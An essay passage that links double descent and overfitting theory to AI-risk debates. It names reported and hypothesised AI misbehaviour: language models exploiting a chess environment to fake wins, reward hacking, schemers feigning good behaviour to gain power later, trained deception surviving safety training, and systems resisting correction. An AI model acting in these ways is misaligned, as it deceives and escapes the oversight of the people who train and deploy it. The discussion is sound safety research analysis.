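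The effect of a shift also depends on which features change. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) separates changes in the strong directions, which contain most of the signal, from changes in the weak ones. Overparameterizing by adding weak directions protects against shifts in the weak directions but not in the strong ones. In the example with tags, if the variance of every weak feature became ten times larger, the error from fitted noise would rise from 1% to 10% of the noise variance. With ten times as many weak features of correspondingly smaller variance, the same shift would raise the error only to 1%.

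A change in how labels depend on inputs can be worse than a change in the inputs alone. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) studies data with one dominant direction, or spike. If the labels depend on the spike differently in the test data than in the training data, overfitting becomes catastrophic once the spike is large enough. A familiar example is a spurious feature that stops predicting the label.

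The remaining difference between the favorable and unfavorable results is whether input changes are related to the model's errors. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) notes that replacing one training example can noticeably change an interpolating model, but mostly in directions that hardly affect its average error. An adversary looks for those directions, which random input changes rarely follow.

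In the example with tags, a change spread randomly over the 10,000 weak features has an average squared effect on the prediction only 1/10,000 as large as that of an equally long change aligned with the fitted coefficients. If the same total variance were divided among 100,000 weak features, the average squared effect of random changes would fall to a tenth of its previous value, but the aligned change would be just as damaging. A search that follows the slope of a learned score also makes aligned changes, even when nobody intends an attack, because the score rises fastest in the direction of the fitted coefficients.

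## What double descent has been taken to show about AI risk

People who write about AI risk disagree about what the success of very large networks implies. Some see it as a reason for optimism, while Evan Hubinger sees it as a reason for worry. Others argue that developers need to limit how hard they optimize powerful AI systems, no matter how well large networks predict new data.

### Whether more capability would cure a Goodhart effect

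The most hopeful inference has three premises:

1. A model with barely enough capacity to fit its training data often has a high test error.
2. Much more capacity removes the harm.
3. Other proxies behave toward their goals as training error behaves toward test error.
4. So an AI system that damages a goal by optimizing a proxy would stop doing so if it became much more capable.

Sohl-Dickstein's advice to add capacity comes closest to this, though he did not extend it to misaligned advanced AI. Some cases do fit it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites an experiment in which language models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to beat a chess engine. Once they inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win, which a model that could beat the engine would not need to do.

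For a proxy in general to show a second descent for the same reason as training error, four conditions have to hold:

- **The optimizer can satisfy the proxy fully.** Extra capacity then stops raising the score and only changes which perfect solution the optimizer reaches.
- **Some perfect solutions are good ones.** If the training labels are wrong for every white dog, no exact fit is right about white dogs.
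- **Something besides the score favors the good ones.** In linear regression, the preference for small coefficients does this if the features suit the task.
- **The evaluation uses the same distribution.** New cases must come from the same source as the cases behind the proxy.

Most of the difficulty is in ensuring that training selects good solutions, because extra capacity adds both good and bad solutions that fit the training data perfectly. Similarly, a more capable AI system can find more ways to get a full score, both honest and dishonest.

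| Condition | School test | Reward model | Complete set of software tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score possible | Yes | Usually not, because the score has no natural maximum | Yes |
| Good outcomes among full scores | Yes, if the marking is right | Unknown | Yes, all of them |
| Something favors the good outcomes | Only if learning the subject is easier than memorizing answers | Partly, through the KL penalty | Not needed |
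| Same distribution | Partly, since later life differs from the test | No, because optimization changes the answers | Yes, the tests cover every input |

If a school knows the 50 questions on a test in advance, its pupils can get full marks by memorizing 50 answers, and more capable pupils will memorize them faster. If the test draws its 50 questions from a bank of 100,000, learning the subject is probably less work than memorizing the answers. The improvement comes from a better proxy, not from more capable pupils.

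A reward model meets fewer of the conditions. Capping its score would create a maximum that answers could reach, but nobody would know whether those answers were good. A KL penalty may help by favoring answers that the starting model would plausibly have given, but it is traded off against the score instead of selecting among answers that have already reached the maximum.

A complete set of software tests checks every possible input. For a program that adds two 8-bit numbers, this takes 65,536 tests, and any program that passes them all always gives the right answer, even if it is only a lookup table. The tests could still miss other faults, such as slowness, but a program that passes has no wrong answers left for a second descent to remove. A complete set for two 64-bit numbers would need about 3.4 × 10³⁸ tests, so programmers use a small sample. An incomplete set is the closest match to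 training error, since a program can pass it either by following the general rule or by recognizing the tests and returning stored answers. More capability helps only if training favors the general rule. It evidently did when Wang and colleagues trained a model on one mathematics problem, because the model's accuracy on other problems kept rising after it had mastered the first.

A thought experiment in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) shows how the inference can fail. A hospital system asks a language model for N operation plans, a classifier estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk. Belrose and Pope expect a very large N to produce plans that exploit the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. If the language model writes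 such a plan once in a million attempts, and no other plan scores as well, 10 million attempts will almost certainly include it. Nothing in the search favors plans that treat the patient, so there is no reason to expect the chosen plans to get better again as N grows.

Belrose and Pope instead use the example to argue that optimizing hard for a learned score tends to produce nonsense rather than a competent plot. The winning plan is useless, but it doesn't involve blackmailing the hospital or hacking the server to change the scores. If they are right, evidence that a system fails badly at its goal is not automatically evidence that it is dangerous.

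### Counting bad solutions

Belrose and Pope's essay mainly disputes an argument that future AI systems will be schemers, which behave well to deceive people while planning to gain power and pursue other aims. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, set out the argument in his report *Scheming AIs*. According to the argument, a system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it behaves well in training in order to pursue that goal later. There are therefore "more" schemers that earn a high reward, so, other things being equal, training should produce one.

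Belrose and Pope answer with a parody:

1. Networks that generalize must compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit can do almost anything on new inputs.
2. If counting possibilities were a sound method, training should therefore produce networks that overfit.
3. In practice, trained networks usually generalize.
4. So counting is not a sound method, and the number of possible schemers is no evidence that training will produce one.

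Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked sums and generalized to new ones. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit all 992 sums has about 430 million digits. A function picked at random from this set, with each equally likely, would get about one new sum in 20,000 right. Written as a decimal, its chance of getting more than half right starts with roughly 185 million zeros after the point.

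Double descent strengthens the parody. A larger network can represent more bad functions, so the counting argument predicts that it should generalize worse. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better and never worse if engineers adjust the starting weights and learning rate to the width in a particular way. This is not true of all networks, since Nakkiran and colleagues found peaks in test error near the interpolation threshold, but error falls again past the peak, which is the opposite of what the counting argument predicts.

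Networks that fit the training data but do badly on new data exist, so their absence can't explain why ordinary training finds good ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks with an extra term that rewarded mistakes on held-out data. These networks classified the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although many bad networks lay close to the path it took.

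Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing favors one over another. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The blog post *counting arguments in ai safety*, from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole disc.

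The 2026 post is less dismissive than Belrose and Pope, and accepts that counting gives some evidence when little else is known. One commenter argued that friendly goals fill only a tiny part of almost any reasonable space of goals, so the choice of space hardly matters. The author replied that most DNA sequences that produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it no legs, yet evolution reliably produced legs. Friendly goals could be just as rare and still be easy to select for, though the author thinks nobody knows how hard that would be.

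#### What the failure of the parody leaves open

Carlsmith replied in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that one failed prediction shouldn't change much. If all we know is that Bob ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, it is reasonable to give a substantial probability to his having chosen a Chinese one. If we then learn that he recently chose golf when there were far more cinemas than golf courses, we know that he likes golf, but little more about his taste in food. Similarly, the fact that networks generalize shows that training favors some kinds of function over others, but this is evidence against scheming only if schemers lack the property that training favors.

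The strongest objection to using generalization as evidence of safety is that a schemer would behave well in training and on new examples from the same source, because behaving well there is part of its plan. We would therefore expect low test error from both a schemer and an honest system.

Belrose and Pope offer some direct evidence about what kinds of functions training produces. They note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This is relevant, but the tendency can't be very strong, because changes too small for a person to notice can reverse an image classifier's answer. Their conclusion that schemers have a probability of "perhaps 0.1% or less" needs much more evidence of this kind, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't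 by itself make scheming unlikely.

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs, not the functions those programs compute. For example, suppose a 1,000-bit memory is filled by tossing coins. If a program for the general rule takes 100 bits, the other 900 can have any values, so the rule turns up with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If a program that memorizes the training data takes 600 bits, the other 400 can specify any behavior on new inputs, so a memorizing program turns up with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The general rule is 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely, even though it is only one function and the memorizing programs compute up to 2⁴⁰⁰ different ones. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks generalize.

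He then applied the same method to goals. Suppose the simplest aligned goal takes 50 bits to specify, while any particular schemer's goal takes 70, with 30 to specify that the system has some long-term goal and 40 to specify which one. But there are 2⁴⁰ of these long-term goals, and all of them lead to scheming, so their combined probability is 2⁻³⁰, about a million times that of the aligned goal.

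The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the 30 being smaller than the 50. Hubinger accepts that this is disputable but expects the simplest deceptive goal to be simpler than the simplest aligned one. Another commenter pointed out that many goals might be neither exactly aligned nor deceptive and still earn a high reward. If there were a million of these at 50 bits each, together they would be about as likely as all the schemers combined. One of the essay's authors also objected that reasoning about random programs need not apply to neural networks.

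Some later work supports half of Hubinger's reply. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes evidence that many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function, and that simple functions occupy a far larger share of the settings than complex ones. Counting parameter settings can therefore explain why networks generalize when the true rule is simple. This evidence doesn't settle whether schemers occupy a larger share of the settings than honest systems. Hubinger said he would be happy to count parameter settings directly, but that nobody understands them well enough.

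### Larger models as simpler models

Hubinger had used double descent in the opposite direction about four years earlier, in *Inductive biases stick around*. His concern was mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself searches for actions that serve some objective, possibly not the one its developers trained it on. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Past the interpolation threshold, larger models generalize better because they do better on the implicit preferences of training.
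2. Those preferences are roughly for simplicity.
3. So among models with zero training error, larger ones are simpler.
4. A mesa-optimizer is a simple, compressed way of producing good behavior.
5. So the reason to expect mesa-optimizers does not weaken as models grow.

He was responding to a common belief that implicit preferences stop mattering with enough data, as a Bayesian's prior does. His "prior descent" account implies that all improvement past the threshold comes from those preferences. A commenter replied that both views can be right, because the preferences matter less when a model of fixed size gets more data and matter more when a larger model is trained on the same data.

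Hubinger uses "simpler" to mean lower in "essential complexity", which excludes the noise in a network's weights and which nobody knows how to measure. He thinks a larger network doesn't have a shorter literal description, because its weights contain a lot of noise. In the 2024 debate he suggested that a larger network could be simpler in this sense because it can run algorithms that need more computation, so training can produce a short but slow algorithm that would not have fitted into a smaller network.

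Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that double descent happens in some situations but was not convinced that it always does, so he distrusted surprising conclusions that depend on it. He also expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterized, with too few parameters to fit all their data, in which case what happens past the threshold wouldn't matter. Shah added that the case for mesa-optimization shouldn't depend on double descent, because humans are underparameterized in this sense and still pursue goals.

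The evidence since then favors Shah on pretraining, where Morris and colleagues estimate that large language models are far from interpolation. Later stages of training use much less data, so Hubinger's description might apply to them. Hubinger's broader point doesn't depend on interpolation. Even a vast training set doesn't settle how a model will behave in situations unlike any in the data, so its behavior there depends partly on the inductive biases of training.

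Premise 4 is harder to defend. One objection is that smoothness and short descriptions are different kinds of simplicity. A commenter noted that two kinds of thing can both be simple without overlapping, just as cats and dogs are both mammals but no cat is a dog. Another pointed out that a search algorithm is short because it repeats the same steps, but a basic network uses each weight only once per input, so it would have to learn every repetition separately and the search would not be simple for it. A transformer reuses its weights on every token but mostly in parallel, which doesn't help with steps that depend on earlier ones. This objection is weaker for a language model that reasons in writing, because it can read its own output and continue from there.

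*You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes a stronger case for the worry without relying on interpolation or on mesa-optimizers being simple. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a model that represents them accurately may be complicated. Training could settle on a simpler and more dangerous pattern even if a perfect learner would infer aligned behavior from the same data. A small-scale version of this occurred in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, where large classifiers relied on spurious features even though every training label was correct.

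Two other works explain why an appeal to simplicity settles little. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* distinguishes finding a preference for small weights or smooth functions from interpreting it as a preference for simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which discusses an idealized method of prediction that favors short programs, notes that any predictor prefers simplicity under some measure of description length. Predicting whether networks will scheme therefore requires knowing which functions count as simple for them, not just that they prefer simple functions.

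Hubinger has also offered experimental evidence from his Sleeper Agents study, in which researchers trained language models to behave deceptively and then put them through safety training. He reports that the safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Critics in the 2024 debate replied that the study tested how well deliberately trained deception survives, not whether ordinary training would produce it. The difference between small and large models is consistent with Hubinger's view that size matters, but it has no direct connection with double descent.

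*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats the question as open. It defines deceptive alignment as a system knowingly pursuing a long-term goal that people don't want and deliberately disempowering them to achieve it. It rates one path to this outcome as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model's implicit preferences and how people deploy it.

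### A limit on optimization, whatever happens to overfitting

*Take Goodhart Seriously*, by Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David, reaches a pessimistic conclusion without discussing double descent. Its argument has four premises:

1. Trained models never satisfy their training objective exactly.
2. The objective is itself only a proxy for what the developers intend.
3. Under strong optimization, the resulting discrepancy can make the goal worse.
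4. Nobody can tell in advance where this begins, because nobody can write the goal down precisely.
5. So developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization.

For premise 1, the paper uses a standard formula:

shortfall on the objective = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

Approximation error arises because a finite model can't represent the ideal solution, and optimization error arises because training stops before finding the best parameters. More capacity reduces approximation error, and past the interpolation threshold it can also reduce estimation error. Double descent can therefore make the shortfall smaller, but it doesn't correct the misspecified objective in premise 2.

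Premise 3 rests on the theorems about tails. According to the paper, avoiding a strong Goodhart effect requires the discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the goal, which is unlikely for something as complicated as human preferences. This condition can mislead in both directions. With a bounded goal and independent normal error, the error has the heavier tail, but harder selection still helps. In the example with a rare "hack", harder selection did harm without any heavy tail.

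The paper also moves from saying that nobody can check the condition to calling the harmful case a "plausible default". This step resembles the counting arguments that Belrose and Pope criticize, in that it treats the good outcome as unlikely because it needs narrow conditions. At one point the paper does count functions, correctly noting that vastly more predictors fit the training data than are ideal, but this was equally true of the network that learned to add.

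The argument is more persuasive if it rests on irreversibility. Developers can often find the turning point by measuring the goal as they optimize, as Gao and colleagues did with a gold reward model. But the paper argues that a highly capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction, because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. If so, a measurement taken after the turning point might come too late to correct the system. Even a modest probability of permanently losing control could then justify stopping early, whether or not harm is the default outcome.

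It is less clear what the limit should be. The paper suggests stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. A margin is hard to set if nobody knows where the danger begins. The evidence for restricting capacity is mixed. Larger agents often did worse in Pan and colleagues' tests, but larger language models were less prone to overoptimization when Rafailov and colleagues trained them directly on preferences. A small model may also be close to the interpolation threshold, where estimation error is highest. Limiting training time or selection strength would avoid that problem.

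*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a formal result by Skalse and colleagues that optimizing a proxy reward can lower the true reward unless strong conditions hold. That result rules out a general guarantee of safety but doesn't show how often harm occurs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls reward hacking a structural instability of proxy-based alignment methods and notes that overoptimization appears with separate reward models, direct training on preferences and best-of-n sampling. It suggests that optimization pushes a model toward differences that the evaluator can't detect. But a score that ignores accuracy doesn't push a model to become less accurate unless accuracy competes with something the score rewards, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

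*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a recent model in which an agent that optimizes an objective over a very large space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability. It also notes that earlier research often takes the proxy as given, without examining how far from the starting model a particular set of preference data can support optimization. Knowing this distance would give developers a limit on optimization, which they could raise by collecting more data. The limit would account only for estimation error, since more comparisons from people who all prefer long answers would not make further optimization safer.
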